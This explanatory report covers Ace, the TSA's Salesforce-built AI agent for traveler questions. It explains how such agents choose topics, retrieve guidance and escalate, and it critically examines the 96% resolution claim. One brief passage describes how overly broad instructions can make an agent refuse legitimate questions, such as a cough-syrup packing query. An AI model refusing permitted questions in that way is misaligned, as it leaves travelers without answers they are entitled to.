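# Ace, the TSA's AI agent for answering travelers' questions

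## What was announced, and how the TSA answered travelers before

Ace is an AI agent that answers the public's questions about airport security for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that screens airline passengers and their bags. A traveler might ask it about carrying liquids, or about getting a medical device through a checkpoint. Salesforce, a software company in San Francisco, built Ace and announced it on September 14, 2026. (An older TSA program for testing checkpoints has the same initials and no connection with it.)

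Congress created the TSA after the attacks of September 11, 2001 (Peterson, *After the 9/11 Attacks, the TSA Was Created*, 2026). The agency is part of the Department of Homeland Security. Its *2024 HISP CX Action Plan*, which covers customer experience ("CX"), reports a workload of more than 750 million passengers a year at over 440 airports. Some passengers have questions before they pack, and TSA staff answer them by telephone, email, text message and social media.

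Salesforce mainly sells customer relationship management software, which businesses and government agencies use to record who contacted them, what those people wanted and what the staff did about it. The company also sells Agentforce, a product for building and running AI agents. In December 2025, Salesforce (2025) announced that the US Department of Transportation would combine its data and systems on the Agentforce platform and use AI agents there, so the TSA is not its only federal customer for this kind of work.

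A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives. In an AI agent, the language model also chooses steps, such as looking something up or escalating the conversation (handing it to a human employee). The agent takes its facts from a knowledge base, a store of approved articles and records, so a reply about liquids can be based on the TSA's current guidance instead of the model's training data.

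### The claims and who made them

The news release was titled "New AI Agent Ace Helps the TSA Support Travelers as They Navigate Airport Security". Targeted News Service, which redistributes press releases, lists it under Salesforce's name. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported on Ace, and the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 summarized that report in Chinese on September 15 in *運輸安全管理局導入AI助理Ace 每月處理十萬旅客詢問* (2026). On September 16, the technology site TechRadar published *Salesforce has built the TSA a new AI agent* (Moore, 2026), and Government Executive published *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month* (Robles, 2026). The published performance figures come from Salesforce.

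The company's two main figures are that Ace handles about 100,000 conversations a month and resolves 96% of inquiries without escalation. Robles explicitly attributes the 96% to Salesforce. Accounts describe that figure slightly differently, and the difference could matter. Robles applies it to "traveler inquiries", while 商傳媒, working from MeriTalk, reports up to 96% of *routine* questions, which leaves out any question somebody decided was not routine. In both versions, the figure counts cases that ended without an employee and doesn't directly measure whether travelers got correct answers.

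Ace went into service during the summer travel peak, according to 商傳媒, so by mid-September it had been running for a few months at most. Because those months were busy, a monthly count from that period may not hold in February.

The same account includes a forecast that Ace will cut the cost of traveler interactions by more than 90% and save the TSA about $11 million in labor over three years. According to the account, Salesforce Public Sector Solutions, the company's line of software for government bodies, developed Ace, which runs on Salesforce Government Cloud. That cloud has been through FedRAMP, the US government program that reviews the security of cloud services before agencies use them.

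Less of the story comes from the TSA, and that part includes no performance numbers. 商傳媒 cites the agency as saying that Ace can answer questions about topics such as the liquids and medical devices mentioned above, and that more complicated cases go to staff. It also reports that Niki French, a customer experience manager at the TSA, said about 3 million people pass through US airports every day and simple questions should not get in the way of a smooth trip. According to French, travelers can use Ace to get quick, accurate information before they reach the checkpoint, which lowers stress there and helps the agency work more efficiently.

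The figures reported alongside French's claim of accuracy cover volume, escalation and cost, but do not include an error rate.

The TSA's *FY24−25 Priority Goal* lists her as Customer Service Branch Manager and as a leader of a federal goal on customer experience. The target was for 80% of surveyed customers to continue to report overall satisfaction with the TSA through September 2025. So she knows the service well and also has a stake in the project's success.

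Salesforce has a more ordinary, commercial stake. Two days after the Ace release, its newsroom posted an item marking a year of "strong growth across government and defense" for Missionforce, its business for those customers. On September 30 it listed the TechRadar headline about Ace, word for word, among its own news. This is normal marketing and isn't evidence that the figures are wrong, but it is a reason to attribute them to Salesforce.

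### The services that people staffed

Before Ace, travelers could ask the TSA questions in several ways. The oldest is the TSA Contact Center, which takes telephone calls and emails. AskTSA, which began in 2015, answers questions sent by text message and social media. AskTSA still ran on outside software shortly before Ace arrived. SamSearch's *Customer Engagement Subscription* (2025) records a September 2025 notice in which the TSA extended an order with Carahsoft Technology, a supplier to government, for AskTSA's text messaging on iPhones and Android devices.

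TSA Cares has a narrower purpose. The TSA describes it as a support service for passengers with disabilities, medical conditions and similar needs. The agency also gathered its travel information for passengers with disabilities on a TSA Cares web page, Federal News Network reported. These travelers probably ask the agency some of its harder questions, since the answer can depend on a particular device or condition. A general rule about medical devices will answer some of these questions, but others need a person who can make arrangements with the airport.

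商傳媒 also names two behind-the-scenes predecessors to Ace, the Customer Service Managers App and the TSA Cares App. The first collects inquiries from email, telephone and social media in one place, so staff no longer have to work through each channel separately. The second supports TSA Cares, which helps travelers with medical needs or disabilities.

Together, these two applications created a central database that supplies the guidance Ace uses to answer questions. The TSA had therefore assembled much of the knowledge base before it offered the public an AI agent. If an entry is out of date, both a human employee and Ace can pass the mistake on, though an employee may have other ways of noticing it.

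### An earlier virtual assistant

The TSA had tried automatic answers before Ace. In its customer experience plan for 2023, the agency said it would add a 24-hour virtual assistant to its website to give "more rapid and thorough resolution for the most common customer inquiries". It did release one, which Federal News Network described as answering frequent questions about airport security and what passengers can and cannot bring, a role very similar to Ace's.

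French, who also explained that assistant, expected it to reduce calls, emails and direct messages because "people should be able to just get their answer right there". She cited a 2023 survey in which 75% of people had used no TSA resources to prepare for their trip.

That survey result complicates the expectation. A website assistant can answer questions that travelers would otherwise have phoned in, but it can also attract questions from the 75% who would otherwise have asked nobody and found out at the checkpoint. Answering those questions may be just as useful to travelers, but it doesn't reduce calls to the Contact Center. It is also unclear how many of Ace's 100,000 conversations replaced a call.

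Ace has not replaced the staff, who still handle complicated cases. It is unclear where travelers can reach Ace, and whether it replaced the website's virtual assistant or works alongside it. 商傳媒 mentions email, telephone and social media, but only as channels that feed the Customer Service Managers App, so Ace itself does not necessarily reply on them.

### How much of the traffic this is

The Salesforce release opens with a figure of "nearly 3 million airline passengers" a day, and French used about the same number. That is about 90 million passengers over a 30-day month, so 100,000 conversations is about one for every 900 passengers.

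The TSA screens three million passengers only on its busiest days, though. Newsroom America's *TSA Screens Record 17.8 Million Thanksgiving Travelers* (2026), which carries a TSA announcement, gives the all-time record as 3,134,613 passengers, on November 30, 2025. The Sunday after Thanksgiving in 2026 passed 3 million and was the agency's fifth-busiest day ever. The average for that holiday week, from Tuesday to the following Monday, was about 2.5 million a day. At that rate, Ace would have one conversation for about every 760 passengers. Using the older round figure of 750 million passengers a year, it would have one for every 625.

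These ratios don't measure the share of *people* who use Ace. The TSA counts a passenger at each screening, so somebody who flies out and back normally counts twice, and one person may start several conversations. A safe estimate is that Ace has between one and two conversations per thousand passengers screened.

The number looks much larger next to the counts for the agency's other channels. Those counts come from the TSA plan for 2024, so they are about two years older than the figure for Ace. The monthly values below are the yearly ones divided by twelve, except for Ace. Its monthly value is the original figure, and its yearly value assumes that the pace holds.

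| Channel | Contacts a year | Contacts a month | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact Center | 2 million | about 167,000 | TSA plan, 2024 |
| Social media team | 2.1 million | 175,000 | TSA plan, 2024 |
| TSA website | 4 million | about 333,000 | TSA plan, 2024 |
| Ace | 1.2 million, if the pace holds | 100,000 | Salesforce, September 2026 |

Ace had existed for only one summer, but its reported pace of conversations was about 60% of the Contact Center's pace of contacts. It was about 29% of the 4.1 million contacts a year that the Contact Center and the social media team had together.

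The units do not match exactly. A "contact" might be a single email or phone call, whereas a conversation with Ace can include several questions. The website row is even harder to interpret. If a quarter of travelers really use some TSA resource before a trip, 4 million looks far too low to count everyone who reads a page on the site, so it probably covers some narrower kind of use. Comparing Ace with the Contact Center and the social media team is more informative, since travelers on those channels ask the agency a question and expect a reply.

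The proportions also don't show that Ace has taken 29% of the work away from anyone. To show that, the TSA would have to publish counts for the Contact Center and AskTSA from before and after the summer of 2026, preferably for the same months in each year, because passenger numbers vary so much by season. If those counts fell by about 100,000 a month while passenger numbers did not fall, Ace would be the obvious explanation. If the counts stayed level, most of Ace's conversations would be new ones, from travelers who previously looked the answer up elsewhere or went without it.

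## How the agent turns a question into an answer

Suppose a traveler types, "Can I bring a 200 ml bottle of liquid medicine in my carry-on?" This question is a good test of an AI agent because a well-known rule would prohibit the bottle, but a less well-known exception allows it.

The TSA's *Liquids, Aerosols, and Gels Rule* allows passengers to take liquids, gels, creams and pastes through the checkpoint in containers of up to 3.4 ounces (100 milliliters), inside one quart-sized bag. Larger containers belong in checked baggage. A 200 ml bottle holds about 6.8 ounces, twice the limit. CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026) reported that the limit was still in effect on September 9, 2026, but that officials were considering a change for some members of PreCheck, the agency's program for travelers vetted in advance.

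The TSA makes an exception for medicine, allowing larger amounts of medically necessary liquids "in reasonable quantities for your flight" as long as the traveler declares them to an officer at the checkpoint before screening starts. So the correct answer is yes, with conditions. The traveler should also take the bottle out of the bag and put it in a separate bin. Officers may test it for explosives, and if it sets off an alarm that they cannot resolve, the traveler may have to leave it behind. The TSA also notes below its list of medical items that the officer has the final say on any item. A reply of just "yes" would be correct, but it would omit the steps the traveler has to take.

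### What is public about Ace's design

Ace takes its guidance from a shared TSA database and runs on a government cloud. Few other details of its design are public, and 商傳媒 does not name the language model Ace uses.

Ace probably runs on Agentforce, since that is Salesforce's product for building AI agents. The steps below are based on Salesforce's general documentation for Agentforce and on how retrieval systems usually work. Ace's settings are not public and could differ.

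The most detailed of these documents is a guide by two Salesforce product managers, Kharrat and van Leuken. They say a customer building an agent can currently choose between a language model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic that runs on Salesforce's infrastructure. If Ace uses the standard product, its model probably comes from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Receiving the message and choosing a topic

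When a traveler sends a message, Agentforce's reasoning engine, the software that coordinates all the later steps, adds the most recent part of the conversation to it. The agent needs that history to make sense of a follow-up such as "What about two bottles?"

The engine keeps only a limited number of past exchanges, however. If a traveler mentions early in a long conversation that the bottle holds a child's medicine, and asks about its size much later, the first message may have dropped out of the history. Builders can guard against this with a variable, a named slot that stores a piece of information for the whole conversation, but someone has to anticipate which facts will matter.

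Next, the language model classifies the request. Agentforce divides an agent's work into topics, which Salesforce renamed "subagents" in April 2026 without changing how they work. Each topic covers one kind of job and has a short description, instructions and a set of actions, which are tasks the agent can perform, such as searching articles or updating a record. An agent for airport security might have one topic for packing rules, another for help with a disability at the checkpoint and a third for lost property.

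To choose among them, the model receives the conversation and the name and description of every topic, but not the topics' instructions at this stage. So if the instructions for the packing topic mention medicine but its description doesn't, the mention cannot help the model choose that topic.

The model can choose only one topic at a time, and the medicine question could fit two of the three above. If the model chooses the topic for disability help, the agent may lack the action that searches the packing rules. Kharrat and van Leuken advise builders to give topics descriptions that clearly differ in meaning and, as a rule of thumb, to have no more than ten topics. A hidden "Off Topic" category covers messages that fit nowhere else. The engine chooses again at every new message, so a wrong choice need not affect the rest of the conversation.

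Once the engine has a topic, it sends the model a second prompt containing the topic's instructions, descriptions of its actions and the conversation so far. The model can then run an action, ask the traveler for more information or write a reply. After an action, it uses the result to choose the next step. This cycle follows ReAct, a method Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The cycle stops when the model judges the request complete, when no suitable action remains or when the engine reaches its limit on calls to the model.

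Kharrat and van Leuken illustrate the cycle with a customer who asks about the warranty on a watch. The agent looks up the customer's orders, finds two watches and asks which one the customer means. Similarly, if a traveler asks about "a 200 ml bottle", an airport agent could ask what is in it. For the medicine question as worded, the agent should search the knowledge base right away.

Overly broad instructions can make the agent refuse questions it should answer. Kharrat and van Leuken warn against telling an agent never to mention competitors, because it may then refuse a legitimate question about connecting to a competitor's product. Similarly, if the TSA used the instruction "never discuss medicines" to keep Ace from giving medical advice, Ace might refuse to answer a traveler's question about packing cough syrup.

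### Retrieval from the knowledge base

Retrieval means finding the passages in the knowledge base that are relevant to the question and giving them to the language model. Before any traveler writes in, software splits each article into passages, often a paragraph or a few paragraphs long, because including the whole library would overload the prompt with irrelevant text.

Where the software splits a page into passages can change the answer. The TSA's list of medical items allows eye drops in carry-on bags at "Less than or equal to 3.4oz/100 ml". The entry for contact lenses, a few lines earlier, says travelers may bring larger amounts of medically necessary liquids if they declare them. Someone scrolling down the page sees both entries, but if the software puts them in separate passages, a search for eye drops may return the limit without the exception.

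A second model then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model has learned to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so a passage about "medically necessary liquids" should get a vector close to that of one about "liquid medicine." When a traveler asks a question, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the software looks for the passages with the most similar vectors.

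A common measure of that similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a question q and a passage p, the formula is:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (√(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²) × √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²))

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The bottom line divides that sum by the vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

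Real vectors usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning a person could name. Suppose instead that there are only three, for how much a text concerns liquids, medicine and carry-on bags. The medicine question might be (2, 2, 1), and a passage on the medical exception (2, 3, 1). The top line is 2×2 + 2×3 + 1×1 = 11. The lengths are √9 = 3 and √14 ≈ 3.74, so the score is 11 / (3 × 3.74), or about 0.98.

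The table gives that score and the scores of two other invented passages. Its last column shows the scores when a traveler doesn't mention the medicine and asks only, "Can I bring a 200 ml bottle in my carry-on?" That question's vector is (2, 0, 1).

| Passage | Vector | Score with "liquid medicine" | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exception for liquids | (2, 3, 1) | 0.98 | 0.60 |
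| General 3.4-ounce rule | (3, 0, 1) | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Advice on labeling pills | (0, 3, 0) | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The second traveler's question leaves out the medicine, which reverses the order of the top two passages. If the software passes on only the best match, this traveler gets the general rule and a firm "no". Passing on the best two would make the prompt longer, but it would give the language model both the rule and the exception, so the model could mention medicine as a possibility. The search finds passages about the right subject, but its formula doesn't compare the bottle's size, 200, with the limit, 100. The language model has to detect later that the bottle is over the limit.

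Searching by meaning can work poorly for brand names, since a traveler may name a syrup without using the word "medicine". Agentforce can combine it with ordinary keyword search, a combination that Kharrat and van Leuken call hybrid search. Keywords help with exact names and specialized terms, but only if they also appear in an article.

The more serious failure is retrieving a passage that is on the right subject but leads to the wrong answer. The "Exemptions" section of the TSA's page on the liquids rule lists only duty-free liquids on inbound international flights. It then instructs travelers to put all other liquids over 3.4 ounces in checked baggage. The page is fine as an account of the general rule, but an agent that retrieved it alone could reasonably tell the traveler to check the medicine. A better source would be TSA's *I am traveling with medication, are there any requirements*,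 a short page that permits medically necessary liquids over 100 ml in carry-on bags and tells travelers to remove them for separate screening.

Old passages also cause problems. An archived TSA page from 2009, *Medications*, said passengers were "not limited in the amount or volume" of liquid medicine they could carry, whereas the current wording allows "reasonable quantities". The old page would score very well on the medicine question because cosine similarity compares subject matter, not dates. The people who maintain the knowledge base have to remove such pages or mark them as out of date.

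### Writing the reply and checking it

The language model now has the question, the topic's instructions and the retrieved passages. Kharrat and van Leuken recommend using a separate action to generate the answer. The action puts the passages into a prompt template, a prepared set of directions with gaps for the question and the evidence, and a language model writes an answer from the completed prompt. The reasoning engine could instead write the answer itself, which would let it use the whole conversation but give it more to do at once.

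The recommended setup also gives the builder more control. A language model can word its answer to the same question differently each time, and sometimes it gives a different answer. With a prompt template, the builder can lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its output varies, but the settings of the reasoning engine's own model are fixed. A lower temperature makes the agent more consistent, which is helpful if its answers are right.

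The model can write a poor reply even with the correct passage in the prompt. It might drop the condition about declaring the bottle, or turn "may not be allowed" into a promise that the medicine will get through. It might also shorten "medically necessary liquids" to "liquids", which would mislead a traveler with a large bottle of shampoo.

Before Agentforce sends the reply, the engine runs what Salesforce calls a grounding check. According to Kharrat and van Leuken, it covers whether the reply rests on information from the actions or instructions, follows the topic's guidelines and stays within the topic's scope. If the model added that travelers need a doctor's letter for liquid medicine, the check should catch the error, because none of the passages above mention such a letter. A language model does the checking, so it can make mistakes too.

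The check compares the reply with the retrieved passages, so it doesn't catch cases where the search retrieved the wrong ones. If the search retrieved only the TSA's page on the liquids rule, the wrong answer "No, please pack it in your checked baggage" would pass because it agrees with that page. For a question like this one, the quality of the articles and the search probably matters more than the final check.

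### Answering or escalating

Finally, the agent sends the reply or escalates the conversation. In Agentforce, the builder decides what triggers escalation and can set this up in several ways.

The simplest way to trigger a handover is a written instruction in a topic. It might direct the agent to hand over any conversation in which the traveler asks for a person or describes a device that the articles do not cover. The language model has to recognize when a case fits. Kharrat and van Leuken suggest a related instruction for account changes, "Do not respond to questions for which no applicable policy could be found." Combined with a handover, this instruction would send a traveler with an unusual device to someone who can investigate.

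A builder can also use a numerical trigger for handing a case to a person. Kharrat and van Leuken describe a model that estimates how likely a case is to need escalation, and an agent that hands the case over sooner if the estimate passes a chosen threshold. A low threshold sends staff many easy questions, but raising it means that some travelers who need a person have to keep dealing with the software.

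The TSA says that Ace's more complicated cases go to staff, but it has not published what makes a case complicated or whether a traveler can get a person just by asking. The TSA lists live help from AskTSA between 8 am and 6 pm Eastern time, every day of the year. If Ace passes cases to the same team, a traveler who needs a person outside those hours would have to wait.

The 200 ml question should not need a person, since the answer is in the articles. It might need one if the traveler adds that the medicine must not be X-rayed. In that case, TSA officers take other steps to clear the liquid, and the traveler goes through additional screening, which may include a pat-down. Even if an AI agent explains this procedure correctly, a worried parent may still want to talk to a person.

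A wrong answer alone does not set off any of these triggers. If the agent confidently tells the traveler to put the medicine in a checked bag, and the traveler believes it and leaves, the conversation ends without escalation.

### Fixed rules and the model's judgment

In the steps described so far, the language model makes nearly all of the choices. Salesforce also offers Agent Script, a language for specifying which steps an agent must always take and which steps are left to the model. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* explains that one symbol marks fixed logic and another marks text for the model. Builders who don't write code can describe what they want in ordinary English, and the software converts the description into a script.

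Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control* gives an example about a late package. The software reads the script from top to bottom. It runs an action that fetches the delivery date, then adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to give the customer that date. It runs a second action to check whether the package is late and, because it is, adds an instruction to apologize. The software sends the prompt to the language model only after finishing these steps, so the model writes the message but doesn't decide whether to look up the date.

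An airport agent could use the same arrangement to search the knowledge base before the model starts answering any question about packing. That would prevent the model from answering without looking anything up, but the search could still return the wrong passage.

Fixed rules suit steps that should happen the same way every time, such as handing over the conversation when a traveler asks for a person during staffed hours, or checking somebody's identity before opening a record. Kharrat and van Leuken recommend ordinary programmed steps for any process with a predictable path, because a language model would add delay, cost and room for error. They also suggest moving a sequence into code once it has more than about three steps.

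A language model is more useful for understanding what people write, because nobody could list every wording in advance. One traveler asks about "liquid medicine", another about "my son's antibiotic, the big bottle", and a third asks whether insulin counts toward the quart bag. Kharrat and van Leuken favor language models where the input is unstructured and the agent has to combine information from varied sources.

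The two approaches also depend on each other. A script might contain the rule "if the container is over 100 ml and the contents are not medicine, advise checked baggage". The computer will apply the rule exactly, but it first needs a value for the contents, which Agent Script lets the builder leave for the language model to fill in from the conversation. If the model records an antibiotic as an ordinary liquid, the rule will produce the wrong advice.

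Kharrat and van Leuken write that scripts let an agent handle compliance work and complex processes "with absolute precision". That fairly describes the order in which the steps run, but it is too strong for the whole agent if a language model reads the question and writes the answer.

It is also unclear whether Ace uses Agent Script. Salesforce's *Legacy Guide* dates the company's new tool for building agents to December 2025, about six months before Ace went into service. Ace's developers had time to adopt it, but they could also have started with the older tool.

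Fixed rules are especially important for personal data. An Agentforce agent runs under a user account, and Salesforce's *Agent Script Blocks* explains that the account's permissions determine which records and resources the agent can reach. If the account has no access to past TSA Cares requests, the agent can't reveal them, however a stranger words the question. Builders can also block an action until a variable shows that the person has verified an email address. The language model cannot override either restriction.

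These controls limit what the agent can look up, but they do not stop travelers from typing in more than they need to. Someone asking about medicine may easily give a diagnosis, a child's name and a flight number when the size of the bottle would have been enough. Protecting those details depends on what the system stores and for how long, which the TSA would have to decide for Ace.

### Menu chatbots and narrower sources

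An older chatbot would handle the medicine question with a decision tree. The traveler might choose "What can I bring?", then "Liquids", then "Over 100 ml", and receive a prepared answer. Some of these chatbots also accept typed questions and use a predictive model to match each one to a branch of the tree. Kharrat and van Leuken compare this kind of chatbot to a novice cook who must follow the recipe, and an AI agent to an experienced chef.

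The comparison is slightly too favorable to Salesforce's product. A menu with a branch for medicine would give every traveler the same approved wording, including the instruction to declare the bottle, so it could not drop a condition or invent a requirement for a doctor's letter. Without that branch, the traveler would reach the general rule and get a wrong answer, much as happened when the AI agent retrieved the wrong page. The menu's weakness is the number of branches it needs. Medicine, baby formula, contact lens solution and gel packs would each need one, and travelers would have to work out which applied to them.

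An agent's answers depend on its sources as well as its method. The chatbot at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, draws only on the airport's own website. That restriction is sensible for questions about parking or restaurant locations, because the airport controls the facts and can correct them. The chatbot's answer about the liquid medicine would depend on whether the airport's site repeats the TSA's exception and keeps its copy up to date.

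Salesforce describes an Agentforce agent at London's Heathrow Airport that uses maps, flight statuses and other live data as well as a knowledge base, so it can help passengers find their way through a terminal. An agent doesn't need live data to answer the question about a 200 ml bottle, but it would need it to tell a traveler how long the security line is at that moment, since no stored article could contain the answer.

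## What "96% resolved without a person" measures

If Ace gives a wrong answer about the 200 ml bottle and the traveler believes it, the conversation is a success by one common measure, because no employee had to step in, but a failure by a stricter one.

The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without escalation, whether or not the traveler got a correct answer:

containment rate = 1 − (escalated conversations ÷ all conversations)

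The verified resolution rate is the share of conversations in which a check shows that the traveler got a correct answer. For a fair comparison with containment, it should leave out conversations in which an employee supplied the answer:

verified resolution rate = unescalated conversations with a confirmed correct answer ÷ all conversations

The verified rate equals the containment rate only if every unescalated conversation ends with a correct answer. In Robles's wording of Salesforce's claim, "without human escalation" describes containment. "Resolved" suggests something more, but how much more depends on how Salesforce defines it.

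### How a conversation can end without an answer

Some travelers give up. A parent who gets a long, general reply about liquids may decide to buy the medicine after landing. Others accept a wrong answer and learn of the mistake at the checkpoint. Some never learn of it because they packed the bottle in a checked bag and nothing went wrong, and they would probably say in a survey that Ace was helpful.

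Other travelers ask again somewhere else. The TSA (2024) reported that AskTSA answered three million questions in 2023, typically within two minutes, so a traveler who doubts Ace's reply can text AskTSA and probably get a second opinion quickly. Ace's records will show a conversation that ended without escalation, even though the traveler took the question to AskTSA.

Travelers who return to Ace with the same question also distort the rate. If someone asks on three evenings and reaches an employee only on the third, two of the three conversations end without escalation. That gives a containment rate of 67%, although Ace never answered the question.

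### The arithmetic of the 96%

At 100,000 conversations a month, a containment rate of 96% leaves 4,000 for staff, or about 130 a day. The TSA could confirm the "without a person" part of the claim by counting handovers.

The other 96,000 conversations are harder to judge. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of them ended without a correct answer. The remaining 86,400 would give a verified resolution rate of 86.4%, and the 9,600 travelers who left without a correct answer would outnumber those who reached an employee by more than two to one.

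The denominator matters too, since 商傳媒 applies the 96% only to routine questions. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 80,000 of the 100,000 conversations were routine. Ace would have resolved 76,800 of them, or 76.8% of all conversations, including any it answered incorrectly. If staff handled everything else, they would have 23,200 conversations a month instead of 4,000. The TSA presumably knows which number is closer, because the difference would affect how many staff it needs.

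The table combines the two uncertainties. Its right-hand column assumes that Ace resolved none of the 20,000 conversations that were not routine.

| Share of unescalated conversations without a correct answer | Verified rate if the 96% covers all conversations | Verified rate if the 96% covers 80,000 routine ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0% | 76.8% |
| 5% | 91.2% | 73.0% |
| 10% | 86.4% | 69.1% |
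| 20% | 76.8% | 61.4% |

All of these error shares are invented, and only a test of Ace's own answers could show which row is closest to the truth.

Salesforce counts Ace's volume in conversations but, according to Robles, applies the 96% to inquiries. If the average conversation contained two inquiries, Ace's 100,000 monthly conversations would contain 200,000 inquiries, and Ace would not resolve 8,000 of them (4%). Each of those could come from a different conversation, so the share of conversations that ended without escalation could be as low as 92%.

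### What Salesforce counts as resolved

Salesforce uses several definitions, and they can classify the same conversation differently. *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*, a Salesforce training unit for Agentforce customers, defines the deflection rate as the share of sessions that ended without escalation to an employee or another AI agent. The containment rate is almost the same, but it doesn't count a handover to another AI agent as an escalation. The abandonment rate is the share of sessions that timed out, by default after two hours, or ended without engagement.

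The same dashboard has a bar chart that sorts sessions into deflected, escalated, abandoned and ambiguous. The chart uses "deflected" more narrowly, for sessions that ended at the user's request. If a traveler reads the answer and leaves without closing the chat, the session counts toward the deflection rate but may appear in the bar chart as abandoned.

Salesforce's worked example, about a fictional resort, seems to use the narrower meaning. The resort's agent escalates 42% of sessions, so 58% end without escalation, yet its deflection rate is only 38%. (The example's rates for deflection, escalation and abandonment add up to 107%, so perhaps nobody should read too much into it.)

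The dashboard also includes a task resolution rate, the share of sessions that an automated detector classifies as fully resolved. This measure comes closest to verified resolution, but a detector that hasn't been given the exception for medicine could pass a session with a confident wrong answer about the 200 ml bottle.

Salesforce defines these terms differently again on its own customer help site, Salesforce Help. It counts any interaction that ends without a handoff to a person as a "resolution", and anyone who starts a session but leaves before asking a question as an "abandon". A customer who asks a question, gets a useless reply and leaves therefore counts as a resolution. The company tracks "customer-confirmed resolution" separately.

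The most precise definition comes from billing. In July 2026, Salesforce began selling Help Agent, a ready-made customer service agent, at $2 per resolution. Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive, explained the rules to Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. A session counts as a resolution if it meets three conditions:

- The customer and the agent exchange at least two turns of messages.
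- The customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative.
- Either the session ends without escalation to a person, or the final feedback is explicitly positive.

Salesforce therefore considers an inquiry resolved, and bills for it, if the customer has a long enough chat, gives no feedback, doesn't ask for a person and lets two hours pass. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next."

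Under Raje's rules, a customer who leaves unhappy without saying so can cost the buyer $2, although Salesforce's launch announcement promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy".

Other companies have similar rules. According to Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel*, which covers two of its customer service products, Copilot Studio counts a session as resolved if the user answers "yes" to a closing survey *or leaves without responding*. The two products can also report different rates for the same chat, because Copilot Studio may split it into several sessions while Omnichannel counts one conversation. If a traveler got good answers about shoes and laptops but needed a person for an insulin pump, counting by question would give two resolutions out of three, while counting by conversation would give none.

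商傳媒 reports the 96% but doesn't explain what counts as resolved, so Salesforce could have used any of these definitions for Ace. Help Agent's billing rules are an unlikely source because that product only became available in July 2026, when Ace may already have been running. If Salesforce used the definition from its help site, the 96% measures only containment. If it used the task resolution detector, the claim is stronger, but still weaker than one checked by someone who knows the TSA's rules.

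### Other agents on the same software

Heathrow's agent, Hallie, is the closest match for Ace, and it too mostly answers general questions about an airport visit. Salesforce's *Agentforce Takes Flight at Heathrow* (June 2025) reports that Hallie resolved 90% of chats without transferring them to a person. Passengers reach Hallie through WhatsApp, and Salesforce says the agent can draw on 800 knowledge articles.

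Southwest Airlines' agent had a much lower case resolution rate of 45% across more than 2 million customer interactions since November 2025, according to Salesforce's *Southwest Airlines® gives every traveler always-on service with Agentforce* (September 2026). Salesforce also describes this as nearly half of *eligible* inquiries. If the calculation excludes ineligible inquiries, the agent resolved an even smaller share of all inquiries.

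Salesforce Help has the longest record, and its rate has fallen. Salesforce reported a resolution rate of 85% for the site in 2025. Around the time the site passed a million conversations, in July of that year, Salesforce executive Bernard Slowey said 5% went to a person, down from 26% at launch, according to *Salesforce Crosses 1 Million Agentforce Conversations*. If the two figures cover the same conversations, 95% ended without escalation but only 85% counted as resolved, so 10% neither reached a person nor got a solution. The 86.4% illustration for Ace shows the same kind of gap, but this one comes from Salesforce's own numbers.

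In June 2026, Salesforce reported that the site's agent had handled 4.3 million inquiries and resolved 70% of them. By November, Salesforce's *The #1 agentic help solution* reported over five million conversations, with "more than 63%" resolved instantly.

These figures look like running totals. If they are, resolved conversations rose from 3.01 million (70% of 4.3 million) to 3.15 million (63% of 5 million), so the agent resolved only about 140,000, or 20%, of the roughly 700,000 conversations added in between. Rounding could raise that share somewhat, but such a large drop is hard to believe. Salesforce more likely changed what it counts. "Instantly" may exclude some slower resolutions, and Salesforce acknowledges that its support metrics are still evolving.

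Two smaller deployments fall in the middle of the range. The agent at Engine, a business travel company, handles 50% of chat cases by itself, according to Business Wire's *Engine Powers Seamless Travel Experiences with Agentforce and Slack*. Smarsh (2026), which sells software for managing business communications, reported a 72% "self-service deflection rate" for its agent, Archie.

| Agent | Date of figure | Reported rate | What the rate counts |
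|---|---|---|---|
| Ace (TSA) | September 2026 | 96% | Inquiries, or routine questions, resolved without escalation |
| Hallie (Heathrow) | June 2025 | 90% | Chats resolved without transfer to a person |
| Salesforce Help | 2025 | 85% | Inquiries resolved |
| Smarsh | September 2026 | 72% | Self-service deflection |
| Salesforce Help | June 2026 | 70% | 4.3 million inquiries |
| Salesforce Help | By November 2026 | more than 63% | Over 5 million conversations, resolved "instantly" |
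| Engine | April 2026 | 50% | Chat cases handled autonomously |
| Southwest Airlines | September 2026 | 45% | Eligible inquiries, over 2 million interactions |

The top two rates in the table explicitly count conversations or questions that did not reach staff, and several of the others may use a stricter test, so the table is not a ranking of quality.

### Why the rates differ so much

The mix of questions could explain much of the gap between Ace and Southwest. The TSA's rule on liquids is the same for everybody, whereas airline customers ask about their own refunds, reservations and lost bags.

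In an invented example, an agent resolves 98% of general questions without staff but only 40% of questions about a customer's own booking. If 97 of every 100 questions are general, its overall rate is 0.97 × 98% + 0.03 × 40%, or about 96%. If only 9 of every 100 are general, the rate is about 45%. A gap as wide as the one between Ace and Southwest could therefore arise without any difference in quality.

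Access to personal records can also affect the resolution rate. An agent that can't see a booking has to pass on most questions about it or send the customer elsewhere. Southwest's agent gives approved answers in the chat but sends customers to the airline's booking website to change a reservation. Salesforce doesn't say whether a chat that ends with such a link counts as resolved. Access doesn't guarantee a high rate, though. Engine's agent uses customer profiles and past interactions but handles only half of chat cases alone, perhaps because customers bring it harder problems.

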